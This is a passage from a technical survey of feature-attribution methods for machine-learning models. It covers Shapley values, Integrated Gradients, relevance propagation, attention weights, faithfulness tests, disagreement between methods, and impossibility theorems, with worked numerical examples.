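The main reply to these examples is that logical relevance and Shapley values measure different things. Someone who doesn't know x₁ learns a lot from x₂ = 1, because it rules out the output of −5. Shapley values count this information, but logical relevance does not, because the value of x₁ here is enough to determine the output. Logical relevance is also all or nothing, so it can't show how large an influence is.

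The reply is correct, but it doesn't help readers who take a score of zero to mean that a feature has no influence. Changing x₁ from 1 to 0 moves the output from 1 to 3, yet x₁ scores zero because two opposite effects cancel out. A fixed baseline may not help. With (0, 0) as the baseline, x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets 4, even though changing x₂ alone doesn't change the output. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports initial experiments that suggest baselines make the problem worse.

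Marques-Silva and Huang suspected that the Shapley formula is wrong because it includes sets of features that should not count in an explanation. Létoffé and colleagues cite later work on correcting the scores. One correction keeps the formula and all the sets but changes the value function. The new function v(S) is 1 if S is sufficient and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature then never changes v, so its score is zero by the null player axiom. In the example, x₁ now scores 1 and x₂ scores 0, the reverse of the original scores.

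A smaller change to the game doesn't always work. Suppose v(S) is the share of inputs that keep the original output when we fix the features in S. In the example, x₁ then gets a score of 0.5 and x₂ gets 0, as one would want. But if a model's only outputs are 0 and 1, this share is either the average output or 1 minus the average output. The scores then change only in sign, if at all, so an irrelevant feature that had the largest score in absolute value still has it.

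The game based on sufficiency avoids this problem, but it requires checking whether each set of features guarantees the prediction for every possible input, which is hard for a large network. Its scores also divide credit for guaranteeing the prediction. They no longer add up to the change in the output, so they don't show how much of that change to attribute to each feature.

### What the uniqueness theorem secures

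None of these objections refutes the theorem. In van Batenburg's version, the analyst chooses the model, the input and a rule that turns each list of kept and removed features into an input for the model. Only one set of scores then satisfies local accuracy, missingness, symmetry and consistency. Two analysts who make the same choices and accept these properties must therefore get the same scores if they compute them exactly. If their programs give different numbers, the cause is sampling error or a bug.

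The theorem provides no basis for choosing the game, and Il Idrissi and colleagues point out that no rule for dividing credit can correct a poorly chosen value function. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that publish attributions, so that readers can see which choices produced the scores.

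## Gradients and attention weights as attributions

Computing Shapley values for a large network can take thousands of runs of the model, while gradient methods need far fewer. The gradient of f with respect to feature i, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the change in f per unit of change in xᵢ when the change in xᵢ is very small. For f(x) = x² at x = 3, raising x by 0.01 raises the output by 0.0601, or about 6 per unit, and the gradient is exactly 6. A saliency map is a picture that shows the size of the gradient at every pixel of an image.

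### Gradient times input and flat regions

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the feature's distance from a baseline x′, which is usually zero:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, the gradient times the input's difference from the baseline is exactly the leave-one-out score for that baseline, but in other models it is an estimate. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the internal parts of language models, describes it as a Taylor approximation, which assumes that the output keeps changing at its current rate all the way to the baseline. For x² at x = 3, with a baseline of 0, the approximation predicts a drop of 18, but the output falls by only 9. Words enter a language model as lists of numbers, called embeddings, so the analyst computes one product for each number and adds the products to get the word's score.

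The approximation fails where the output is flat, a problem called saturation. Take f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises with x until x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises f from 0 to 1. Neural networks contain many max(0, ·) steps, and probabilities also flatten out near 0 and 1. The slope of a probability p with respect to its log-odds is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.001 at p = 0.999. When a spam filter is nearly certain, the gradient of its probability is therefore tiny for every word.

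Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, made avoiding this failure a requirement, which they call sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in just one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. They point out that LIME doesn't guarantee this either, because all its samples may come from the flat region.

### Integrated Gradients

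Their own method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the saturated example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in the output.

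Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). Both gradients are 1 at the input, so gradient times input gives each feature 1. The total is 2, although the output rose by only 1, because the method counts the interaction twice, as leave-one-out did in the spam table. Integrated gradients averages each gradient along the line from the baseline to the input. On that line, the gradient for x₁ equals the value of x₂, which is α, so its average is 0.5. The same is true for x₂, so each feature gets 0.5.

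The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) whenever f is continuous and has gradients almost everywhere. At each small step along the line, the output changes by the sum of each feature's gradient times its movement, and Integrated Gradients adds up these products separately for each feature. In practice, the analyst replaces the integral with a sum over m points. With 10 points, taken at the end of each step, the product example gives 0.55 per feature, and with 100 points it gives 0.505. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They recommend checking the total and adding points if it is off.

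Most of the method's axioms have counterparts among Shapley's:

| Axiom for Integrated Gradients | Requirement | Shapley counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). | Completeness |
| Sensitivity to a lone difference | A single differing feature that changes the output gets a nonzero score. | Follows from completeness |
| No credit for unused features | A feature that f doesn't depend on gets zero. | Null player |
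| Linearity | The scores for a·f₁ + b·f₂ are the same weighted sum of the separate scores. | Additivity |
| Symmetry preservation | Interchangeable features with equal values and equal baselines get equal scores. | Symmetry |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores. | Automatic, since the game contains only outputs |

### The choice of path and baseline

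The straight line is one of many paths from the baseline to the input. In the product example, we could raise x₁ to 1 first and then x₂. While x₁ rises, x₂ is still 0 and the output stays at 0, so x₁ gets an attribution of 0 and x₂ gets 1. Changing one feature at a time like this is the same as adding the features in a fixed order, and averaging the attributions over all orders gives the Shapley value with a fixed baseline.

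Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always preserves symmetry. They acknowledge that averaging over several paths, as Shapley values do, can also preserve it, and that Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can disagree. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), x₁ is the smaller number along the whole line, so Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Shapley values give each feature 0.5, because the output stays at 0 until both features are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective". Shapley values are more useful for understanding what happens if x₂ is removed, since the output would then fall to 0.

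Economists knew the straight-line rule before 2017 as the Aumann-Shapley value, a way to divide a project's cost among its users. It extends the Shapley value to games with infinitely many tiny players. If we cut each feature into thousands of equal pieces and add them all in random order, about the same share of every feature is present at almost any moment, so the process follows the straight line.

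*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives integrated gradients from several sets of axioms. Sarpong and Commey think this agreement strengthens the case for the method, but add that each proof fixes the class of attributions and the integration path in advance.

The path also matters because the model has to process every point on it. Sundararajan and colleagues criticized Shapley values for using unfamiliar inputs, but their own method has the same problem. Nguyen (2026) notes in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that the line between two embeddings passes through points that correspond to no real word. Researchers who changed the path to address this got different scores.

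Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that the model scores near zero and that contains no signal, such as a black image. A near-zero score alone isn't enough, because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero, and attributions computed from that baseline would partly reflect the alteration. However, a black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, even if the pixel belongs to a black cat that the model has recognised. For text, they use an embedding of all zeros. No word has this embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero naturally represents a complete lack of importance.

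The method has led to discoveries that researchers could confirm in other ways. In a network that predicts how molecules behave, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms got identical scores although they had different neighbours. They inspected the architecture and found that it did not fully combine information from atoms and pairs of atoms, so it treated such atoms alike. In a question classifier, the scores showed that the name "charles" pushed the model towards classifying a question as yes/no. The method's image maps also look sharper than gradient maps, but that is weaker evidence. Researchers test such maps separately by randomising the network's weights.

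### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from 2015, treats the output as an amount of "relevance" and passes it backwards through the network. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they added to its activation, so the total ideally stays the same at every layer. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs added 4 and 2 to its activation, they receive relevances of 4 and 2. LRP is harder to apply to transformers, the networks behind most language models, because they also multiply quantities that both depend on the input. AttnLRP, a 2024 version for transformers, splits the relevance of such a product equally between its two factors.

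You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show that splitting a product's relevance equally between its two factors makes the scores depend on how the formula is written. For example, if a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 as (2 × 3) × 4, the last factor gets 12 and the others get 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the first factor gets 12 instead. Both formulas give the same output for every input, so the different scores violate implementation invariance. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives each factor 8 in both cases.

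### A path that switches experts

Integrated Gradients has trouble with mixture-of-experts models, which include several language models. These models replace some layers with many parallel blocks called "experts". For each token, a router scores the experts, picks the few with the highest scores, and combines their outputs using weights based on the scores. As α moves along the path, the weights change smoothly, but the router may suddenly switch to another expert, and the output may jump.

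Gradients don't capture jumps in a function. Suppose f(x) = x up to x = 0.5 and f(x) = x + 1 above it. From 0 to 1, the output rises by 2, but the slope is 1 everywhere except at the jump. Integrated Gradients therefore gives x a score of 1, which is half the actual change, and using more points on the path doesn't correct this.

Nguyen measured the effect in OLMoE-1B-7B, a public mixture-of-experts model, on 60 questions from a standard question-answering dataset. The quantity explained was the logit of each generated token, and the baseline was the zero embedding. The completeness error is the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in the logit, totalled over the answer's tokens and divided by the total change. It can exceed 100% when a coarse sum overshoots.

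When the router chose experts afresh at every point on the path, the median error was 56% with 20 points, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so adding points did not reliably reduce it. Nguyen then made the model reuse the experts it had chosen for the real input and let only their weights vary. The median error fell to 37% with 50 points and 17% with 200. Fixing the choice of experts lowered the error for all 60 questions with 50 points and for 57 of them with 200. Smaller trials on two other models, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Mixtral-8x7B, also had large, erratic errors. Fixing the choice changed these errors substantially, but they did not settle at a low level.

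This makes the switching a convincing explanation for most of the error. However, with the experts fixed, the scores leave out any influence a word has through the choice of experts. At least part of the remaining 17% probably has a more ordinary cause. Large language models may need many more points than the networks of 2017. Nguyen also tested his own company's Steerling-8B, where the discrete choices stay fixed along the path, and its error was still 26% with 128 points and 18% with 256.

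The ranking of the tokens can be useful even when the completeness error is large. For 91% of the tokens OLMoE generated, removing tokens in the order of their scores lowered the logit faster than removing them in random order. The size of the completeness error was only weakly related to how well the ranking did.

With Integrated Gradients, the ranking of prompt tokens depends on whether the explained score is a token's probability p or its log-probability. A plain gradient gives the same ranking for both, since the two sets of gradients differ only by the factor p. Integrated Gradients averages gradients over a path on which p changes, so explaining the probability gives more weight to the parts of the path where p is high. On OLMoE, the rank correlation between the two sets of Integrated Gradients scores was only 0.47.

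### What attention weights are

Language models also compute numbers that look like attributions. An attention layer combines information from different positions in a text. It computes a weight αₜ for each position t, using a softmax so that the weights add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average Σ αₜ hₜ, where hₜ is the list of numbers that the network has computed for position t. Because the model already computes one weight per position, many papers have displayed the weights as a heatmap over the text to explain a prediction.

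A position contributes its attention weight multiplied by hₜ, so the weight alone doesn't measure its contribution. Suppose three words have weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their hₜ are the single numbers 0, 3 and 1. The output is 0.7. The second word contributes 0.6 of this, and the first contributes nothing despite having the largest weight. Sundararajan and colleagues add that a word can influence the output by routes that bypass attention.

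In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention weights as attributions in networks that process a text word by word in both directions and then apply a single attention layer. They compared the weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation with a maximum of 1. The average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out, depending on the dataset and class. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients was higher, between 0.48 and 0.84. The correlation was probably lower in the first networks because their hₜ already contains information from the surrounding words. A high weight at "waste" may therefore apply to the whole phrase.

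They then kept the trained network and changed only the attention weights. For one negative film review, shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. Moving the weight from "waste" to "was" also gave practically the same prediction. Across the datasets, a search often found very different weights that left the output almost unchanged. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes, where a few words are strong evidence and moving the weight away from them changed the prediction.

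### The reply and later evidence

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations but dispute the experiments with altered weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace instead inserted new weights directly, separately for each text, which doesn't show that any actual model would produce them. The film reviews in the data average 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so many weightings can be expected to give the same result. On two of the datasets, both of news texts, a network with equal weights for all words did almost as well as one with learned weights, so these datasets can't show much about attention either way.

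Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete second models to match the original predictions with different attention weights. This worked, although the weights differed less than those inserted by hand. To find out whether the new weights were as good as the old, they gave both to a simple classifier that sees each word without its neighbours. The table gives its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1:

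| Weights given to the simple classifier | Diabetes notes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From the original attention model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From the second model | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful on both datasets, so they aren't arbitrary. On a third dataset, about anaemia, the second model's weights did just as well. But this test measures whether the weights pick out words that matter for the task, while an attribution has to pick out the words this particular model relied on. A second model with the same predictions and different weights is evidence against reading the weights as attributions. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede much of this. They distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its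 output, and they advise caution about seeking a single faithful explanation in attention.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) concludes that researchers who want faithful scores for input words should use methods designed to produce them, such as gradients. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) still predicted no quick end to the dispute.

Transformers complicate the matter because they have many attention layers, each with several sets of weights. Attention rollout combines the layers by multiplying their tables of weights, but it still ignores the values that the weights multiply. You and colleagues compared it with other methods on BERT, a transformer from 2018, which they trained to classify film reviews. They also included CP-LRP, a version of relevance propagation that treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance only through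 the values. The table gives the average correlation with leave-one-out scores:

| Method | Single sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Leave-one-out is an imperfect standard because it misses words that duplicate each other, and BERT is small and old. Still, the result is evidence against using attention rollout as a substitute for ablation. It also weakens the advice to switch to gradients, because Integrated Gradients did no better. When You and colleagues removed words in the order of their scores, rollout separated important from unimportant words better than Integrated Gradients on both datasets. The two versions of relevance propagation also did best in that test, although AttnLRP breaks implementation invariance, an axiom that Integrated Gradients satisfies.

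Attention also concentrates on tokens that carry no content. Much of it often goes to the marker that opens the text, which researchers call an attention sink. Gradient scores can have the same problem. In Nguyen's tests of Integrated Gradients on OLMoE, formatting tokens received 36% of the total absolute attribution, much of it on the opening marker. An analyst can't correct for this from the attention weights alone, so some newer methods for long prompts use ablations to learn how much each set of weights should count.

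## How faithfulness is tested and what an attribution lets a reader infer

A study by You and colleagues evaluated attention rollout and gradient methods by comparing their scores with leave-one-out scores and by removing words in the order of their scores. Both tests measure faithfulness, which is how well the scores predict what the model does when its input changes. Plausibility only requires that an explanation look right to a person. In the experiment with wolves and huskies, LIME's map was faithful because it highlighted the snow the classifier relied on, even though snow is a poor reason to call an animal a wolf. A map that highlighted the animal's face would have looked more plausible but misrepresented that classifier.

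It's easy to confuse faithfulness with plausibility when you judge an explanation by eye. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compare attribution methods for language models and state that they measure only faithfulness. But they also illustrate their own method, Grad-ELLM, with a negative film review in which it marks the phrase "very little positive", while other methods tend to mark "positive" or words near it. Grad-ELLM's explanation is plausible because a human reader would pick the whole phrase too, but reading the review can't show whether the model relied on that phrase.

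### Removing features in the order of their scores

The most common tests remove features and measure how the output changes. For a deletion curve, the analyst removes features from the full input, starting with the highest attribution score, and records the output being explained after each step. If the scores are faithful, the output should fall early. For an insertion curve, the analyst adds features to an empty input in the same order, and the output should rise early. Researchers usually reduce each curve to its average height, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

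In the spam table, three removal orders give these deletion curves (swapping "free" and "prize" changes nothing):

| Order of removal | Full message | One removed | Two removed | All removed | Average height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| free, prize, meeting | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| free, meeting, prize | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| meeting, free, prize | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

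Leave-one-out scores, Shapley values and all the LIME fits rank "meeting" last, so they produce the best curve. Their scores add up to totals between 0.69 and 1.10, while the filter's output rose by 0.70. The curve depends only on the order of the features, so it doesn't test whether the sizes of the scores are right.

Two related measures use only the k highest-scoring features, a set we can call T:

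comprehensiveness = v(D) − v(D without T)

sufficiency = v(D) − v(T)

A good T has high comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the output a lot, and low sufficiency, because keeping only T hardly lowers the output. For "free" and "prize" together, comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 and sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10. The two measures can conflict when features duplicate each other. If two documents in a prompt state the same meeting date, either document alone has a sufficiency of 0, which is good, and a comprehensiveness of 0, which is bad.

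All these tests run the model on inputs with gaps, and Huang and Chan point out that the output can change because the text is unusual rather than because an important word is missing. Most models haven't had the training with masked words that Madsen and colleagues gave theirs.

Removal tests also favour methods built on the same removal rule. Leave-one-out gives its highest score to the feature whose removal lowers the output most, so no method can beat it on comprehensiveness for k = 1 if the test removes features in the same way. The patch of clear sky, for example, scores high under occlusion because a grey square looks odd there. A deletion test with grey squares would confirm the high score, while a test that fills the gap from neighbouring pixels would contradict it. A study that reports a deletion curve should therefore state the removal rule, and a result that holds under several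 rules is more convincing.

### Retraining, random weights and planted answers

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid the problem of unfamiliar inputs with a test called ROAR ("Remove and Retrain"). They replaced the highest-scoring pixels of every image with a constant value, trained a new network on the altered images, and measured how much accuracy fell. Because the new network had seen blanked pixels during training, a drop in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried useful information. Across several large image collections, many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. Only certain methods that combine many noisy gradient maps did better.

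As with any retraining, the new network in ROAR may use the remaining features differently from the one the scores explain. If we delete "employed" from the earlier loan data and retrain, the new model can use the payslip instead and lose no accuracy. A method that gave all the credit to "employed", the only column the original model used, would then fail the test. In this respect ROAR is closer to the conditional removal rule than to the marginal one. It also requires access to the training process. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, object that people often explain models they can't inspect, let alone retrain.

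Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a check that takes much less computation. They replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers and computed the saliency maps again. If a map stays the same, it can't be explaining anything the network learned. Plain gradient maps changed, but the maps from guided backpropagation, a method that produces crisp outlines of objects, hardly changed when they randomized the higher layers.

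This check shows why a sharp Integrated Gradients map is weak evidence of faithfulness. With a black baseline, black pixels always score zero, so the outline of a white digit on a black background remains visible even if the network is random. Passing the check is also weak evidence, because a method only has to depend on the weights in some way, and even a formula that turned them into noise would pass.

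Researchers can also build a model whose reasons they already know and check whether the scores recover them. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with their sparse text classifiers and their snow detector. Researchers must confirm that the model uses the planted cue, because a trained model may reach the same predictions another way. Success is weak evidence that a method works on models that combine many cues, and Krishna and colleagues note that real applications rarely have a known answer to compare against. A developer can build a model to mislead explanation methods that rely on altered inputs, so a method that works on models from cooperative researchers may still fail in an audit.

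### Language model metrics that reward keeping more words

Some newer metrics avoid removing a fixed set of words. Normalised soft sufficiency, or Soft-NS, uses scores between 0 and 1 and keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. A word that is not kept has its embedding set to zero. The evaluator then measures the distance H between the next-token probabilities for the full text and for the altered text, and computes

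Soft-NS = max(0, H₀ − H) / H₀

where H₀ is the distance when every word is blank. A result of 1 means that the kept words were enough to reproduce the original probabilities.

Huang and Chan found a flaw in this metric. A method that gives every word a score of 0.9 keeps about 90% of the text, so the output barely changes, although the scores don't distinguish between words at all. They demonstrated the effect on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from 2024:

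| Method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in the last layer | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |

Random scores beat Integrated Gradients, most likely because they kept more than four times as many words. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of the text. For example, squaring the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 lowers their mean from 0.50 to 0.36 without changing their order. Huang and Chan repeat the comparison for shares from 5% to 95% and average the results.

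With this correction, random scores came last in sufficiency, averaged over five datasets, on both models in the main comparison, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters. But on the corresponding measure of comprehensiveness, random scores beat two of the eight real methods on one model and three on the other. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half the words. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the models need the surrounding text or because the methods rank the top words badly.

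Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but Huang and Chan designed both the metric and the method. They acknowledge that Grad-ELLM produces spread-out scores, which suit a soft metric, and that it may do less well on deletion and insertion curves. The random scores alone show the flaw in the old metric, so that finding doesn't depend on this comparison.

### Six methods, different answers

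Analysts can also compare different methods' explanations of the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies in the United States, all of whom used tools such as LIME and SHAP at work. Almost always, 22 of them ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. Most cared about which features ranked highest, in which order and with which sign. Because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities, only one considered the sizes of the scores comparable across methods.

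The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one method explains a refused loan by debt, income and age, in that order, and another by income, debt and postcode. They share two of their top three features, so their feature agreement is 2/3. Neither shared feature has the same rank in both, so their rank agreement is 0. Sign agreement counts the shared features that have the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires the same rank as well. The other two compare how the methods order all the features or a chosen few. One uses rank correlation, and the other uses the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

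Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on tables, text and images. One of the four was SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. The results varied greatly:

- On records of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants.
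- On news sentences, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.
- On photographs divided into patches, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90.
- On single pixels of the same photographs, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001.

The choice of features may therefore matter as much as the choice of method. Sampling noise probably does not explain most of the disagreement, because the researchers used enough samples for the scores to settle, or far more than usual.

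Some of the disagreement is legitimate. On the tables, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two groups disagreed with each other because they measure different quantities. For the customer with no late payments, for example, the gradient was 3 and the contribution was 0. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is right. Their argument works when the methods measure different quantities, but it doesn't help an analyst who gets two answers to one definite question.

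In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked those who saw a disagreement which explanation they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7.0% of those that involved that method. Their reasons included a method's theory or age (33%), a better match with intuition (32%) and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). People who choose by intuition favor explanations that look plausible, and may well reject one that exposes a fault in the model because it looks wrong.

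Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five described no way to resolve them, and two suggested a measure of faithfulness. The paper's main figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or had no answer, is based on these 14 people, so it is a rough indication at best.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes that developers train a model so that different methods give more similar explanations of it. This could spare users some confusion, and a model that is simpler near each input may be easier to explain. But two methods can agree and both be wrong about what a user wants to know.

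### Agreement without matching effects

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether agreement is a sign of faithfulness. They used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a language model's internal numbers as a list of features, most of which are zero at any moment. People can often attach a meaning to the active ones.

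The researchers trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict from 116 of these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They explained the probe's output with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, and averaged each feature's scores over 2,000 sentences. The methods agreed with one another at rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Next, the researchers increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". The scores matched these effects poorly:

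| Method | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

After a correction for the number of tests, only the two correlations of 0.28 were statistically significant.

The researchers also trained a linear probe, for which the three methods give identical scores. Despite this agreement, the correlation between the scores and the size of the effects was only 0.26. The agreement follows from algebra, so the second and third methods add no evidence to the first.

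It's hard to conclude much from the low correlations, because the scores explain the probe, while the effects come from GPT-2's own output. Madsen and colleagues point out that a probe can find information in a model that the model itself doesn't use, so a score that is right about the probe may still be wrong about GPT-2.

Averaging causes another problem. For the linear probe, a feature's average score is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's average over the 2,000 sentences and its average over the 100 baseline sentences. Both sets are random samples of similar sentences, so this difference, and therefore the sign of the score, is largely sampling noise. Scores for individual sentences don't have this problem, but when Xie and Al-Moubayed compared SHAP scores for 100 single sentences with the effects of switching active features off, the average correlations for the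 neural probe were only 0.08 for size and 0.09 for direction. The evidence comes from one small model and one task, but it is enough to show that agreement can't replace a test against the model.

The same study also tested the scores against known changes. The researchers added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence in 100 cases and deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence in another 100. They then measured the probability that the scores ranked an autoencoder feature that had changed above one that had not, which is 0.5 for guessing. SHAP reached 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions, even though 77% of the deletions moved GPT-2's output in the expected direction.

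Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. The baseline may also contribute, because most of these features are zero most of the time. A feature that a deletion switches off therefore ends up near its average value, and SHAP gives it a score near zero. In either case, a feature with a low score in the shortened sentence may still have contributed to the change.

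### What complete and linear scores can't settle

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on how well someone who sees only the scores can answer a yes/no question about how the model behaves near an input, such as whether a slightly higher income would lower an applicant's predicted risk of default. Better sampling can't remove this limit, nor can a better choice of method within a large class.

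The theorem assumes that the attribution method is complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are, and it takes the average output over the baseline inputs as the baseline output. It also assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, meaning that the class contains models that behave differently near the input and can compensate for the difference elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

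One feature is enough to see how the proof works. Suppose a bank predicts risk from income alone, the applicant earns 30,000, and the baseline consists of two people who earn 10,000 and 50,000. Here are two possible models, with straight lines between the listed incomes:

| Income | Risk under model A | Risk under model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 30,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50,000 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

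Both models predict a risk of 0.5 for the applicant and an average risk of 0.3 over the baseline. Income is the only feature, so every method that satisfies completeness gives it a score of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 under both models. But earning more lowers the risk under model A and raises it under model B, so the applicant can't tell from the score whether to raise or lower their income.

We can repeat the construction for almost any behaviour near 30,000. We draw the curve we want around that income and adjust the risks at 10,000 and 50,000 until the average is 0.3 again. This works only if the baseline includes incomes outside the region we are asking about and the bank could be using either curve. If we knew the model was a straight line, we could recover the slope from the score, unless the applicant earned exactly the average.

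Suppose a model has more features and is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. Marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients are linear, so we can treat the functions one at a time. Both methods also give no credit to features that a function ignores, so each feature's score depends only on its own function, and the same construction works for every feature.

Models A and B have the same scores, so any rule for reading the scores must treat them alike. If the rule answers "more income lowers the risk" with probability p, it is right about model A with probability p and about model B with probability 1 − p. The two success rates always add up to 1, the same total as tossing a coin without looking at the scores.

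Kumar and colleagues had already given an example of a feature that received a positive score when it was at its best possible value. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such failures are unavoidable for a class of methods and questions. They apply the result to three common uses of attribution: describing a model's local behaviour, finding features the model should not rely on, and advising people how to change a decision.

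### Limits of the theorem and direct queries

The theorem is a worst-case result. It proves that any reading of the scores fails for some models in the class, but not that it often fails for typical trained models. An analyst may find by experiment that, for a particular family of models, high scores usually go with large local effects. The theorem shows that completeness and linearity don't guarantee this, so the evidence has to come from the experiment.

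It also doesn't concern how the scores divide the gap between this output and the baseline average, which is what completeness is about, and it doesn't cover methods that aren't complete. A plain gradient, for example, correctly gives the direction of the effect of a sufficiently small change in income under both models above, although it can be wrong for larger changes.

Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, so methods will unavoidably disagree. This claim goes beyond the theorem, which allows for complete and linear methods but limits what a reader can infer from any one such method's scores.

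*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, that separate scores for each feature fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also shows that scores for groups of features can succeed. In the spam filter example, a separate score of 0.40 for "free" and "prize" together described the filter better than any three individual scores could. *Sum-of-Parts* criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering only negative results, but they also proposed querying the model directly.

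Someone who has stated a question precisely can often answer it by running the model on the relevant inputs. The applicant above needs one more run, at an income of 31,000, to learn whether a raise of 1,000 would lower the risk. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that running the model repeatedly can work better than many complex attribution methods for such tasks.

Answering a question about many possible changes takes more trials. Suppose the applicant wants to know whether any mix of small changes to income, debt and savings would raise the risk above 0.6. If 5% of the possible mixes do so, n random trials miss all of them with probability 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 59. Rarer exceptions need more trials, and random trials can never rule them out. But the applicant knows what the trials measured and how often they might miss an exception, and a score of 0.2 provides neither piece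 of information.

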